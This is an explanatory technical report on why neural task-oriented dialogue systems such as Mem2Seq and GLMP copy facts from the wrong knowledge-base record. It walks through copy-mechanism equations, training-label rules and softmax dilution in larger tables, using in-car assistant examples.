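# Wrong-entity errors in knowledge-grounded dialogue generation: why systems copy from the wrong record, and how often

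## How a dialogue system copies facts from a table, and what counts as a wrong entity

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps someone do a practical task through conversation, such as finding a gas station, booking a restaurant, or looking up an appointment. The facts it needs are in a table, called the *knowledge base*, which can be different for every conversation. Since about 2017, researchers have built many of these systems as a single neural network that takes in the conversation and the table and produces the reply one word at a time. Such a network can produce a fluent sentence that contains the wrong fact.

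Qin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever*, illustrate this with an in-car assistant. The driver asks for the address of the gas station, and the assistant has eight places to draw on:

| Name | Type | Address | Distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigona Farmers Market | grocery store | 638 Amherst St | 3 miles | car collision nearby |
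| Cafe Venetia | coffee or tea place | 269 Alger Dr | 1 mile | car collision nearby |
| 5672 Barringer Street | certain address | 5672 Barringer Street | 5 miles | no traffic |
| Valero | gas station | 200 Alester Ave | 2 miles | road block nearby |
| Stanford Childrens Health | hospital | 899 Ames Ct | 5 miles | moderate traffic |
| Palo Alto Garage R | parking garage | 481 Amaranta Ave | 1 mile | moderate traffic |
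| Teavana | coffee or tea place | 145 Amherst St | 1 mile | road block nearby |
| Willows Market | grocery store | 409 Bollard St | 5 miles | no traffic |

The correct reply is "Valero is located at 200 Alester Ave". The faulty reply, "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct", gives the hospital's address.

Qin and colleagues offer that sentence as an illustration, but real outputs are similar. *Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) shows several networks' replies to a driver who wanted tea and then agreed to hear the address of Palo Alto Cafe. One network gave the address as 329 El Camino Real, which that conversation's table lists as the address of The Westin, a rest stop.

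In this report, a *record* is one row of the knowledge base and holds everything stored about one place. An *attribute* is a column, and an *entity* is any single value in the table, including "2 miles" and "no traffic" as well as names. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, instead call a whole row an entity, so their table of "7 entities" has seven rows.

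### From scores to a copied value

In the Valero sentence, "is", "located" and "at" come from the network's vocabulary, a list of words that its builders fix before training. The name and the address come from the table. The network fetches them with a *copy mechanism*, or *pointer*, which uses *attention*, a set of weights for how much each input item counts at this step.

The weights come about as follows. At each step of the reply the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) that sums up the conversation and the words written so far. Every item it could copy has a vector too. A learned function compares the two and gives item $j$ a score $u_j$, higher for a better match. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

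$$a_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

Suppose the network has just produced "located at" and, using made-up scores, gives the gas station's address, "200 Alester Ave", a 3, the hospital's address, "899 Ames Ct", a 1, and "2 miles" a 0. The resulting weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network copies the gas station's address, which is the one the driver needs. If the hospital's address had scored 4, the network would have copied that instead, and the sentence would have been just as fluent.

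For a real set of weights, Qin and colleagues plotted what their own trained system computed at this very step. Within the Valero row the address had a weight of 0.817, the name 0.071, the type 0.052, the traffic report 0.043 and the distance 0.017. (That system had already set the other seven rows aside, so the five weights add up to 1.)

The network also has to settle, at each step, whether to copy at all. Many designs do this with a *gate*, a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for every word. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, give the cleanest version, which they built for summarising news articles. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the next word is $w$ is

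$$P(w) = g\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-g)\sum_{j:\,x_j = w} a_j$$

Here $P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$ is the probability of $w$ as an ordinary vocabulary word, and $x_j$ is the text of item $j$. In a well-trained network, $g$ is near 1 when "located" should come next and near 0 when the address should. The sum on the right adds the weights of all items with the same text, so "5 miles", which appears in three of the eight rows above, gets weight from all three.

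Some systems depart from the general formula with a gate. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) has no separate gate because a single softmax covers both vocabulary words and copyable words. Madotto and colleagues use a hard gate. They add a dummy item to the pointer's options, and when the pointer selects it, the network writes a vocabulary word. Otherwise the network copies the selected item, without blending the two methods.

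All of these networks select one value at a time, whereas older pipeline systems select a whole record. The system in Wen, Vandyke and colleagues' *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016) turns the user's wishes into a database query, picks one of the matching restaurants at random, and keeps it until the user's criteria rule it out. A separate network writes a sentence with blanks, and the program fills every blank from the chosen record. Such a system can still misunderstand the request and choose a bad record, but it can't attach one restaurant's phone number to another's name. However, Wen and colleagues had to train the part that tracks the user's wishes on annotated dialogues, and much of the appeal of the single network was that it removed this extra labelling.

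### How copying came into dialogue systems

Researchers introduced copying mainly to handle names, because a network with a fixed vocabulary cannot write a word outside it. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) describes the usual workaround, which was to emit a placeholder meaning "unknown word". In an example from See and colleagues, the baseline summary of a story about Muhammadu Buhari, newly elected president of Nigeria, opens with two placeholders where his name should be. Gu and colleagues give a dialogue example in which someone introduces herself as Chandralekha and a polite reply has to repeat the name. They compare copying to rote memorization, "requiring less understanding but ensuring high literal fidelity". The comparison is fair, since a copied address has every digit right even when it comes from the wrong record.

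Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) introduced the pointer in *Pointer Networks* to solve a geometry problem, listing the points in a set that lie on its outer boundary. The possible answers are the input points, so their number changes with every problem and a fixed vocabulary won't work. Earlier networks used attention weights to blend the inputs into a summary. Vinyals and colleagues noticed that the weights were already concentrating on the correct point, so they dropped the blending and used the weights as the output. With 50 points, the pointer network found the exact boundary in 72.6% of cases, against 38.9% for a network with ordinary attention.

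Eric and Manning (2017), in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*, applied copying to restaurant booking. Their network could copy only knowledge-base entities that had already appeared in the conversation.

The same year, Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, gave the network direct access to the table. They broke each record into *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as (Valero, address, 200 Alester Ave). The subject and relation together form a key, whose vector is the sum of the word vectors for "Valero" and "address". At every step, the network scores every key and gives that score to the key's value, which is ranked against ordinary words in an enlarged vocabulary. The vocabulary represents table values by stand-in labels, and when the network picks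 one, the program looks up the real value and substitutes it. The tables in their data have at most 230 triples.

Madotto and colleagues then combined the two sources in Mem2Seq. It stores the words of the conversation and the triples of the table in one memory, and reads that memory in several passes, or *hops*. Each hop adds its result to the query for the next, and the weights of the last hop serve as the pointer. When the pointer selects a triple, the network outputs its object.

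Copying fixed the problem with names. In one of the simulated tasks that Madotto and colleagues used, the system mostly has to give a restaurant's phone number or address on request. A network with attention but no copying got 57.2% of its responses exactly right. Mem2Seq with three hops and an older copying network both got 100%, even for restaurants that never appeared in the training dialogues. But each conversation in that task contains the facts of only one restaurant, so the system can't copy from the wrong record.

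Later designs changed how the copying happens. In 2019, GLMP (the global-to-local memory pointer network) first wrote a *sketch response* with placeholders such as @address, which a pointer then filled. Wan and colleagues recount that many builders then turned to pretrained language models. Some feed the table in as text along with the conversation, and others train the facts into the model's parameters.

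### What counts as a wrong entity

A *wrong-entity error* is a response that gives an entity from the knowledge base, but the wrong one for the request. Four versions of this error are possible with the table of eight places.

| Kind | The driver asks for | The reply | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | the gas station's address | "The address is 899 Ames Ct." | It is an address, but the hospital's. |
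| Wrong attribute | the gas station's address | "Valero is located at 2 miles." | The record is right, but this is its distance. |
| Mixed records | a place for coffee | "Teavana is at 269 Alger Dr." | The name is Teavana's and the address is Cafe Venetia's. |
| Wrong pick among several that fit | the nearest grocery store | "Willows Market, 409 Bollard St." | Both markets are grocery stores, but Sigona is 2 miles nearer. |

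These two ideas overlap. "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct" contains a wrong-record error and is also a mixed-record response, since it joins the name from one row to the address from another. It still helps to keep the ideas separate, because a response can be consistent and useless. "Stanford Childrens Health is 5 miles away at 899 Ames Ct" takes all its values from a single record and is true, but it doesn't help a driver who needs gas. In the coffee example, by contrast, either place would have suited the driver, but the sentence about them is false.

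The wording of a reply doesn't always show which record it came from. All eight addresses in the table are different, so a pointer to the wrong row produces an address that is clearly wrong. But "road block nearby" appears in both the Valero and Teavana rows, so a network that copied it from Teavana when asked about Valero would be correct by chance. Counts of wrong-entity errors based only on the responses miss these cases.

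Some requests have more than one good answer. If the driver wants coffee, Cafe Venetia and Teavana both qualify, and even "the nearest" doesn't separate them, since each is 1 mile away. Naming either one is arbitrary, but hard to call an error. A careful human assistant might ask which one the driver wants. In a dialogue that Eric and colleagues print from their data, a driver wants the time of "my optometrist appointment", the calendar has three of them, and the assistant lists the three companions and asks which one the driver means. Wen and colleagues instead programmed their system to choose a match at random and keep it. A network that selects values one by one has neither policy built in, and when two records fit equally well, it can take the name from one and the address from the other.

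Two other faults often appear in the same sentence as a wrong entity. An *invented value* is one that appears nowhere in the table. An *omission* leaves out a value that the driver asked for. The reply about Palo Alto Cafe contains two wrong entities and an invented value. It gives The Westin's address, then says the cafe is 3 miles away with no traffic. No place in the table is 3 miles away, so the distance is invented. The table lists "no traffic" for three other places, but moderate traffic for the cafe. At the same point in the conversation, a simpler network produced only "The is at at", which is an omission.

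Whether a wrong value counts as an invention or a wrong entity depends on the table. "3 miles" is an invention in the tea conversation, but it would be a wrong entity if given as the distance to Valero in the table above, where Sigona Farmers Market is 3 miles away. How the value got into the sentence doesn't matter. The network that gave The Westin's address had no copy mechanism and generated the address from its vocabulary, but a copied address would have sent the driver to the same rest stop.

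### Four collections of conversations

Most research on these errors uses the same four datasets. The datasets differ greatly in how many records a system has to tell apart, which limits the errors that can occur. Each dialogue usually comes with a *condensed knowledge base*, a small table prepared for that dialogue alone.

The Valero table comes from the **Stanford in-car dialogues**. Eric and colleagues had 241 online workers play driver and car assistant, and collected 3,031 dialogues split almost evenly between calendar, weather and navigation. The worker playing the assistant saw a private table of six or seven rows with five to seven attributes. The researchers filled these tables with random values, so a network can't guess Valero's distance from general knowledge and has to read it from the row. Wan and colleagues count between 0 and 8 records per dialogue, with a mean of 5.95. The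 count is 0 for some calendar dialogues, which need no table. The system has more items to choose from if they are counted as triples, and Madotto and colleagues give an average of about 66 per dialogue.

**CamRest** covers restaurant search in Cambridge, England. Wen and colleagues gathered about 680 dialogues over a database of 99 restaurants. Users could search by food, price and area, and ask for details such as the phone number and postcode. *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2018) removed the annotations so that a single network could train on the text alone, and split 676 dialogues into 406 for training, 135 for validation and 135 for testing. Qin and colleagues hired people to attach a table to each dialogue. Wan and colleagues report that these tables have between 0 and 57 records, with a mean of 1.93. Many CamRest dialogues must therefore have at most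 one record, which leaves no other record to copy from by mistake. A low error count on CamRest is therefore weaker evidence that a system chooses the right record than the same count on the in-car data.

**MultiWOZ** is by far the largest collection of dialogues between people. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, recorded 10,438 dialogues between a "tourist" and a "clerk", covering seven domains from hotels to the police. Work on copying from tables mostly uses a small part of it. Qin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Fusion Network for Multi-Domain End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialog*, attached a table to each of 2,097 dialogues about restaurants, attractions and hotels (1,839 for training, 117 for validation, 141 for testing). Each table has seven records. Hotels in the same city have a lot in common, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-Feedback Knowledge Retrieval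 for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, say that such similarity between records makes it hard for a network to learn which one is relevant. In their example, the network rates "Milton" as the most relevant record when the right one is "Chesterton".

A real service would not have a separate seven-row table built for each caller, so some researchers merge all the small tables in a dataset into one. According to *Retrieval-Generation Alignment for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2023), this gives 223 records for MultiWOZ and 112 for CamRest. CamRest's original database has only 99 restaurants, so some presumably appear twice with slightly different details.

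The **bAbI dialogues** are artificial restaurant bookings. For *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) wrote a simulator that generates them from fixed sentence patterns, with 1,000 training dialogues for each of five tasks. The dialogues draw on two knowledge bases of 600 restaurants and 4,200 facts each, or seven facts per restaurant. A dialogue in the fifth task, which combines the other four, uses about 24 facts, the equivalent of three or four restaurants. In the third task, at least three restaurants match the request, and the system has to propose them one at a time, from the highest rating down, until the user accepts one. This requires it to compare records. The fourth task, on which Mem2Seq scored 100%, covers phone numbers and addresses. It involves only one restaurant, so the system can only confuse attributes, such as giving the phone number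 for the address. Bordes and colleagues kept the second knowledge base out of the training dialogues and built an extra test set from it, in which the restaurants, cuisines and locations are all new to the system.

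## What the equations of a copy mechanism allow to go wrong

Mem2Seq's successor, the global-to-local memory pointer network (GLMP), is a good system to take apart. Wu, Socher and Xiong (2019), in *Global-to-Local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, set out the whole of it in eleven short equations. Their example is another driver who needs gas, with a new table:

| Name | Type | Address | Distance | Traffic |
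|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toms house | friend's house | 580 Van Ness Ave | 3 miles | heavy |
| Coupa | coffee or tea place | 394 Van Ness Ave | 2 miles | moderate |
| Panda Express | Chinese restaurant | 842 Arrowhead Way | 2 miles | no |
| Stanford Express Care | hospital | 214 El Camino Real | 5 miles | no |
| Valero | gas station | 200 Alester Ave | 4 miles | heavy |
| Starbucks | coffee or tea place | 792 Bedoin St | 1 mile | heavy |

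The driver says "I need gas", and GLMP replies that Valero is 4 miles away. The driver then asks for the address, and GLMP answers "Valero is located at 200 Alester Ave". Both replies are right. Tracing the second reply through the network shows which parts the equations guarantee and which depend on what the network learned.

### How GLMP builds a reply

GLMP keeps the table and the conversation in one memory, as Mem2Seq does, and copies the object of whichever item a pointer selects. The table's triples come first, followed by the words of the conversation in the same three-part form, so the driver's word "gas" becomes (user, turn 1, gas). A longer value counts as a single token, so the network copies an address whole or not at all. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, 2019), a thesis that presents both models, shows one such token, "270_altarie_walk".

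Each item's vector is the sum of the vectors of its words. A recurrent network, which reads the conversation word by word and carries a state forward, adds its state at each word to that word's vector. It adds nothing to the triples, so the vector of (Valero, address, 200 Alester Ave) starts out the same whatever the driver has said.

The network reads this memory in hops, as Mem2Seq does. In symbols, with $q^k$ for the query at hop $k$ and $c_i^k$ for the vector of item $i$:

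$$p_i^k = \text{softmax}_i\big(q^k \cdot c_i^k\big), \qquad q^{k+1} = q^k + \sum_i p_i^k\, c_i^{k+1}$$

Wu and colleagues tried versions with one, three and six hops.

Before GLMP writes anything, it reads the memory once with a summary of the conversation as the query. At the last hop it computes the *global pointer*, a number between 0 and 1 for every item:

$$g_i = \text{sigmoid}\big(q^K \cdot c_i^K\big)$$

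The sigmoid function maps each item's score to a number between 0 and 1. Unlike attention weights, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so ten items can all get 0.9. A high number means the item is likely to be useful somewhere in the next reply.

A second recurrent network then generates the sketch response, which for this question is "@poi is located at @address" (*poi* stands for point of interest). Its initial state combines the conversation summary with the result of reading the memory. At each step, it uses the previous sketch token to update its state $h_t$, then predicts the next token from that state.

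When the next token is a placeholder, the *local pointer* has to find a value for it. GLMP multiplies every item's vector by its global number $g_i$ and then reads the memory again, this time with $h_t$ as the query. In the version with one hop, item $i$ gets the weight

$$L_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,g_i\,(h_t \cdot c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,g_j\,(h_t \cdot c_j)}}$$

and the network copies the object of the item with the highest weight, skipping any item that it has already copied in this reply:

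$$\hat{y}_t = \text{Object}(m_{i^*}), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, L_{t,i}\,R_i$$

Here $m_i$ is item $i$ of the memory, and $R_i$ is 0 if the network has used that item and 1 otherwise.

Training adds up three losses with equal weight. One penalises wrong tokens in the sketch, another wrong global numbers, and the third penalises the local pointer for putting too little weight on the correct item. But the dialogues contain only the text of a human reply, with no annotation of the correct item, so the training program has to infer the source of each value by matching text.

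### Separate choices for the name and the address

The network fills the sketch "@poi is located at @address" by applying the final formula twice, and the reply is true only if both copied items come from the same row. The formulas don't refer to rows, and the factor $R_i$ tracks only individual items, so after copying Valero's name, the network can still copy the address of any of the six places.

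The only link left between triples from the same row is a shared word. (Valero, distance, 4 miles) and (Valero, address, 200 Alester Ave) both contain "Valero", and their vectors overlap to that extent. Some systems split records even more finely. In an example from *Aging Memories Generate More Fluent Dialogue Responses with Memory Augmented Neural Networks* (2019), a dentist appointment with four values (event, date, time and companion) becomes twelve triples, because each value can be the subject for the other three. *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the loss of relations within a row as a drawback of triples in general.

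GLMP also has a gap of its own: the name it copies has no influence on the address it copies, apart from the rule against reusing an item. The sketch network takes in its own previous tokens, which are placeholders. When it reaches @address, it has taken in "@poi is located at" but not the place that the pointer chose for @poi. The state $h_t$, the global numbers and the item vectors would all be the same if the pointer had chosen Toms house.

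Mem2Seq does have such a link. Its decoder takes in the word it has just produced, so "Valero" is part of its state when it selects an address. The network can therefore learn to match the address to the name, although it isn't forced to. According to Wu, wrong entities in Mem2Seq's replies were one reason for building GLMP. GLMP added a filter and a sketch but removed the only path by which an earlier copy could guide a later one.

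GLMP can still get a whole sentence right because both choices start from the same summary of the conversation and use the same global numbers. If the driver has asked for gas and the table has only one gas station, Valero, the summary and the numbers both favour the Valero triples, so the two separate choices agree.

That common cause is weaker when two records fit. Suppose the driver asks for coffee, which both Coupa and Starbucks serve. With made-up scores, Coupa's name might get 2.1 and Starbucks' name 2.0, while Coupa's address gets 1.8 and Starbucks' address 1.9. The reply is then "Coupa is located at 792 Bedoin St", which is false because that is Starbucks' address, although each choice was decided by only 0.1. If each choice were an independent coin toss between the two cafes, half of replies with two values and three quarters of replies with three would mix the records. Real scores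 are not independent, so these figures are an upper end for two equally good records, not an estimate.

All of this follows from the equations, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often the name and the address in a reply came from different rows. An obvious way to prevent such mixing is to choose a row first, as Qin and colleagues proposed. Their design selects the row most likely to support the reply, and the decoder can copy entities only from that row.

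### An address placeholder accepts any item

The final formula takes the maximum over the entire memory, so the candidates for @address include the six addresses, every distance, traffic report and name in the table, and every word of the conversation. The equations therefore allow replies such as "Valero is located at 4 miles" and "Valero is located at need".

The sketch network uses $h_t$ to predict that the next token is @address, and the pointer separately uses the same $h_t$ to score the items, without taking the predicted placeholder into account. In a well-trained network, a state that leads to @address will also match address triples well, because the two occur together in training. But no step checks that the item the pointer chooses matches the placeholder.

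The global pointer doesn't solve this problem, because GLMP computes it only once per reply. Consider the reply "Valero is 4 miles away at 200 Alester Ave". An ideal global pointer gives high numbers to both the distance and the address, because the reply needs both. The two values most likely to be swapped therefore pass the filter most easily.

The filter also doesn't fully remove an item. Multiplying the item's vector by a number near 0 brings its score near 0, but its term in the softmax is then close to $e^0 = 1$, so it still gets some weight. With $g_i = 0.1$, an unwanted item's score falls from 4 to 0.4, as intended. But a score of −4 *rises* to −0.4, and the item's term in the softmax grows from 0.02 to 0.67. The filter therefore lowers an unwanted item's score only if that score was positive. If the right item has a score of −1 and $g_i = 0.9$, its score becomes −0.9, and it gets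 less weight than the unwanted item at −0.4. Training can steer the scores away from such cases, but the formula allows them.

A strict check would be easy to add. The program already uses a list of every value's type to turn training replies into sketches, for example by replacing "200 Alester Ave" with @address. The same list could stop the pointer from filling a placeholder with an item of another type. This would prevent wrong-attribute errors whenever the sketch has the right placeholder, but the pointer could still copy the hospital's address, which is of the right type.

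Wu mentions that an address placeholder can receive "4 miles". This is direct evidence of this weakness in a trained network, but it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

### Training labels that point to another record

To train the local pointer, the program needs a position in memory for each word $y_t$ of the human reply. The rule is to take the *last* item whose object matches the word:

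$$\text{label}_t = \max\{\,z : \text{Object}(m_z) = y_t\,\}$$

If no item matches, the label is an extra empty item at the end of the memory. The rule works well for "200 Alester Ave" because only one triple in the table has that object. It doesn't work well for "heavy" because Toms house, Valero and Starbucks all have heavy traffic, and Starbucks comes last.

The global pointer has a different rule. Its label is 1 for every item whose object occurs anywhere in the human reply, and 0 for the rest. Suppose the reply is "Valero is 4 miles away with heavy traffic", and nobody has mentioned a distance or the traffic before. The two rules then give these labels:

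| Item in memory | Label for the global pointer | Label for the local pointer |
|---|---|---|
| (Toms house, traffic, heavy) | 1 | none |
| (Valero, distance, 4 miles) | 1 | correct item for "4 miles" |
| (Valero, traffic, heavy) | 1 | none |
| (Valero, address, 200 Alester Ave) | 0 | none |
| (Starbucks, traffic, heavy) | 1 | "correct" item for "heavy" |

The sentence is about Valero, but the local pointer's label for "heavy" is in the Starbucks row. The global pointer's labels mark all three traffic reports as equally useful, so neither set of labels identifies the triple that makes the sentence true.

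Besides leaving the record open, the local rule can train the pointer to copy from the wrong one. The loss for one word is $-\ln L_t(\text{label}_t)$, so only the weight on the labelled item counts. Suppose the correct triple is Valero's traffic report, but the label is on the Starbucks triple. If the pointer puts 0.8 of its weight on Valero and 0.1 on each of the other two triples, its loss is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3. If it had put 0.8 on Starbucks, the loss would have been 0.22. Training therefore lowers the score of the right triple and raises that of the wrong one, and this correction is stronger the more weight the pointer put on Valero.

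How many values does this affect? Apart from the names, the table has 24 cells. Five of them contain a value that occurs again further down in another row:

- the traffic reports of Toms house, Panda Express and Valero
- Coupa's distance
- Coupa's type

A reply that mentions one of these five would train the local pointer on another place. This problem affects half of all the traffic reports but none of the addresses.

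Weather tables are likely to be much worse. One that Wu prints gives a condition, a low and a high for seven cities on each of seven days, or 147 values. Wu and colleagues count only 65 distinct values across all the weather dialogues. If the memory stores each value as its own item, at least 82 of the 147 must have a duplicate further down, though some of these duplicates will be in the same city's row.

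A wrong label causes errors indirectly. In the conversation it comes from, copying "heavy" from Starbucks produces the same sentence as copying it from Valero. The output would be wrong with a different table, in which the traffic to Starbucks is light. The network can't learn to prefer later rows, because the triples carry no mark of their position, so the label is in effect a random pick among the places that share the value. The network probably learns to give the place's name little weight when the question is about traffic.

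If so, a trained pointer should find the right row more reliably for addresses than for traffic reports. Wu and colleagues did not measure this, though it would be simple to do, and they did not try other label rules, so the effect of the labels remains a deduction. They did remove the whole global pointer, which lowered their scores on the in-car dialogues, so the filter helps on balance even with its loose labels. The labels cannot by themselves explain the most familiar error, giving the address of another place, because addresses rarely repeat. At most, poor training on traffic reports could also make the pointer less reliable for addresses, because it uses the same word vectors for both.

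#### Words from the conversation take precedence

Since the conversation comes after the table in memory, the label for a word that appears in both always points to the conversation. In the reply "Valero is at 200 Alester Ave", the label for "Valero" points to the assistant's previous turn, which already contains the name, while the label for the address points to a triple in the table. Copying the name from the conversation is sensible, but this training example does not teach the network that the name and the address belong to the same row.

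In other cases the value comes from a part of the conversation about a different place. Coupa and Panda Express are both 2 miles away. Suppose the assistant has said "Coupa is 2 miles away", and the driver then asks about Panda Express. For the reply "Panda Express is 2 miles away", the label for the distance is the "2 miles" in the sentence about Coupa. A pointer that learns from such examples to repeat the last distance mentioned will be wrong when the two distances differ.

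Ordinary words also get pointer labels. The driver's question "What is the address?" contains "is", so the "is" in the reply trains the local pointer to point at the driver's "is". GLMP never uses the pointer at that step, because the sketch network generates ordinary words directly. Some of the pointer's training therefore goes into choices that GLMP never uses.

#### Mem2Seq has the same rule

The rule for the local pointer predates GLMP. Madotto and colleagues define Mem2Seq's labels with the same formula, which picks the last matching position in a memory that lists the table first and the conversation second. When the correct response gives "heavy traffic" for Valero, Mem2Seq is therefore also trained to point to the Starbucks record.

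The rule has wider consequences in Mem2Seq, which has no sketch. Its pointer also decides whether to copy at all, so the labels shape that decision too. Any word that has appeared in the conversation counts as something to copy, and the network learns to write a word from its vocabulary only when the memory doesn't contain it. But Mem2Seq has no global pointer, so it isn't trained on the labels that mark every matching item as useful.

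Other formulas avoid the problem of a single label. See and colleagues' summariser, for instance, adds up the weights of all items with the same text before computing the loss. In the gas station example, the network would get full credit for pointing at any of the three traffic reports. It would not learn which one is right, but training would at least not push it away from Valero.

*DKAF* (2023), a method for training dialogue systems on tables that no longer agree with the recorded dialogues, keeps the table and the conversation apart. One part of it predicts a hidden entity with two pointers, one for each source, and a learned number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends them:

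$$P(e) = \lambda\, P_{\text{table}}(e) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{conversation}}(e)$$

A blend like this allows training without specifying in advance whether "2 miles" came from the table or from an earlier sentence, but it doesn't identify the correct row of the table.

One could also prefer triples whose subject appears in the reply. That would pick out Valero's traffic report in the example above, but it would fail for "It's 4 miles away with heavy traffic", which doesn't name the place.

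### More records, more competitors

In a softmax, every item takes some weight from all the others, so the right item's share depends on how many others there are. Suppose its score is 3 higher than that of its rivals, and the rivals all have equal scores. Among $n$ items, it gets the weight

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + (n-1)} = \frac{20.1}{20.1 + (n-1)}$$

This weight is 0.77 among 7 items and 0.26 among 57. These sizes are realistic if each record contributes one candidate, such as its address, because the small MultiWOZ tables have 7 records and the largest CamRest table has 57. In the merged MultiWOZ table, which has 223 records, the weight falls to 0.08.

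A larger lead makes up for a larger table. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026), which proposes a new kind of attention layer, guarantees that the top item among $n$ has a weight of at least $1-\delta$ once its lead reaches $\ln\frac{n-1}{\delta}$. For a weight of at least 0.9, a lead of 4.1 is enough among 7 items, 6.3 among 57 and 7.7 among 223.

The lead thus has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for language models. A trained network can't increase its lead indefinitely. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if all scores stay between fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as items are added. GLMP meets that condition because its vocabulary, word vectors and range of recurrent states are all fixed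 after training.

#### Why the top choice survives, and when it doesn't

GLMP copies the item with the highest weight, so a low weight does not in itself make it copy the wrong value. The softmax divides every item's term by the same total, which never changes their order. An item with a weight of 0.26 still ranks first if each of the other 56 items has a weight of 0.013.

Learned scores are never exact, and their errors can rank a wrong item above the right one. This can happen if just one wrong item's score is too high, so it becomes more likely as the number of wrong items grows. The last column below assumes that each score has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.

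| Items | Weight of the right item with a lead of 3 | Lead that guarantees a weight of 0.9 | Chance that a rival comes out on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.77 | 4.1 | 7% |
| 57 | 0.26 | 6.3 | 26% |
| 223 | 0.08 | 7.7 | 42% |

The chances depend entirely on the assumed size of the errors. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, because two triples that share an attribute and a value differ only in a name, and their scores tend to rise and fall together. But whatever the size of the errors, the chance of a mistake grows with the table, even if the network is no worse at scoring any single item.

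Low weights can also cause errors before the final choice. Each hop adds a weighted blend of all items to the query. If the right item makes up only a quarter of that blend, the other three quarters come from wrong items, and the next hop compares the items with a query that partly describes those wrong ones. This can happen even in GLMP with a single hop, because the sketch network's starting state includes a blend from the first reading of the memory. Wu observed a related problem in plots of Mem2Seq's attention, where the last hop tended to make mistakes when its weights were not concentrated on one item.

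Experiments on other kinds of networks have distinguished errors caused by diluted weights from errors caused by wrong scores. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, used a card game in which a network has to judge whether any two cards on the table complete a set with the card in hand. Networks trained with 8 cards on the table were right in 72.0% of deals with 364 cards. When the same trained networks used only the top-scoring pairs instead of a blend, they were right in 99.8%. The scores were therefore good, and blending caused nearly all the errors.

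Another task gave the opposite result. The network had to find the highest-priority item in a set, and it had trained on sets of at most 16 items. On sets of 4,096, it was right only 36.3% of the time, even when it simply took the item with the highest score. Its scores contained small constant errors that depended on the kind of item. In small sets, the priorities were too far apart for these errors to matter, and training never removed them. In large sets, closely ranked items had priorities that differed by less than the errors.

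GLMP's final step takes the top item, which protects it from the problem in the card game but not from the one in the priority task. Its earlier readings of the memory are blends and are vulnerable to both problems.

Both problems also appear together in a language model. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the document in its input that answers a question. The right document contributed 0.91 of the output of an important attention layer when the input held 500 documents, but only 0.01 when it held 10,000. Such a layer has many parallel attention units, called *heads*. With 5,000 documents, at least one head still ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, although the combined ranking of all heads did so for only 6%. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked it first for only 8%.

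Reducing the competition by limiting the later layers to the 256 most promising of 10,000 documents raised the share of correct answers from 0.2% to 18.8%.

These tests involve hundreds or thousands of competitors, while an in-car dialogue has about 66 triples on average, and GLMP was trained on tables of the same size as those in its test. So when a table lists six places, a wrong address is less likely to come from crowding than from a request that fits two records. Crowding becomes a more plausible cause when a system trained on small tables is given a merged one.

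A network also can't solve the problem by widening every gap between the highest score and the rest. Veličković and colleagues show that dot-product attention can produce sharp weights only if the values in the network are large. Large values make the network more likely to overfit its training data and to give the wrong item the highest score.

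## What people find when they read the responses

The equations of a copy mechanism show which errors are possible, but finding out which ones a trained network makes requires reading its replies and comparing them with the table. Some researchers who did this described typical mistakes, and others asked people to rate each reply from 1 to 5. Only those who counted the correct entities measured how often a wrong one occurs.

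### Mistakes that builders describe

Wu and colleagues went through GLMP's faulty replies and described four kinds of mistake:

- In the artificial restaurant bookings, GLMP sometimes kept proposing a highly rated restaurant that the user had already rejected.
- When several records fitted the request, such as two doctor's appointments in one calendar, GLMP could barely tell them apart.
- The sketch sometimes had the wrong placeholder, and the pointer then copied the wrong value.
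- The sketch sometimes had the right placeholder, but the pointer filled it with another kind of value, such as a distance where an address belonged. The "4 miles" in Wu's thesis is an example.

GLMP's equations allow the confusion over appointments and the misplaced distance. They also allow the system to suggest rejected restaurants again, because the rule against copying an item twice applies only within a single reply.

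Wrong placeholders are a separate problem, because the pointer can fill them correctly and the response can still fail to answer the question. If the driver asks for an address and the sketch is "@poi is @distance away", the response gives a distance instead. Checking each value's type against its placeholder would prevent the "4 miles" error but not this one.

Wu and colleagues include a weather dialogue among their examples of failures. The human reply was "dew is predicted in danville on thursday", but GLMP's reply forecast clear skies for the same city and day. The sketch was also correct, but the pointer copied the wrong weather condition.

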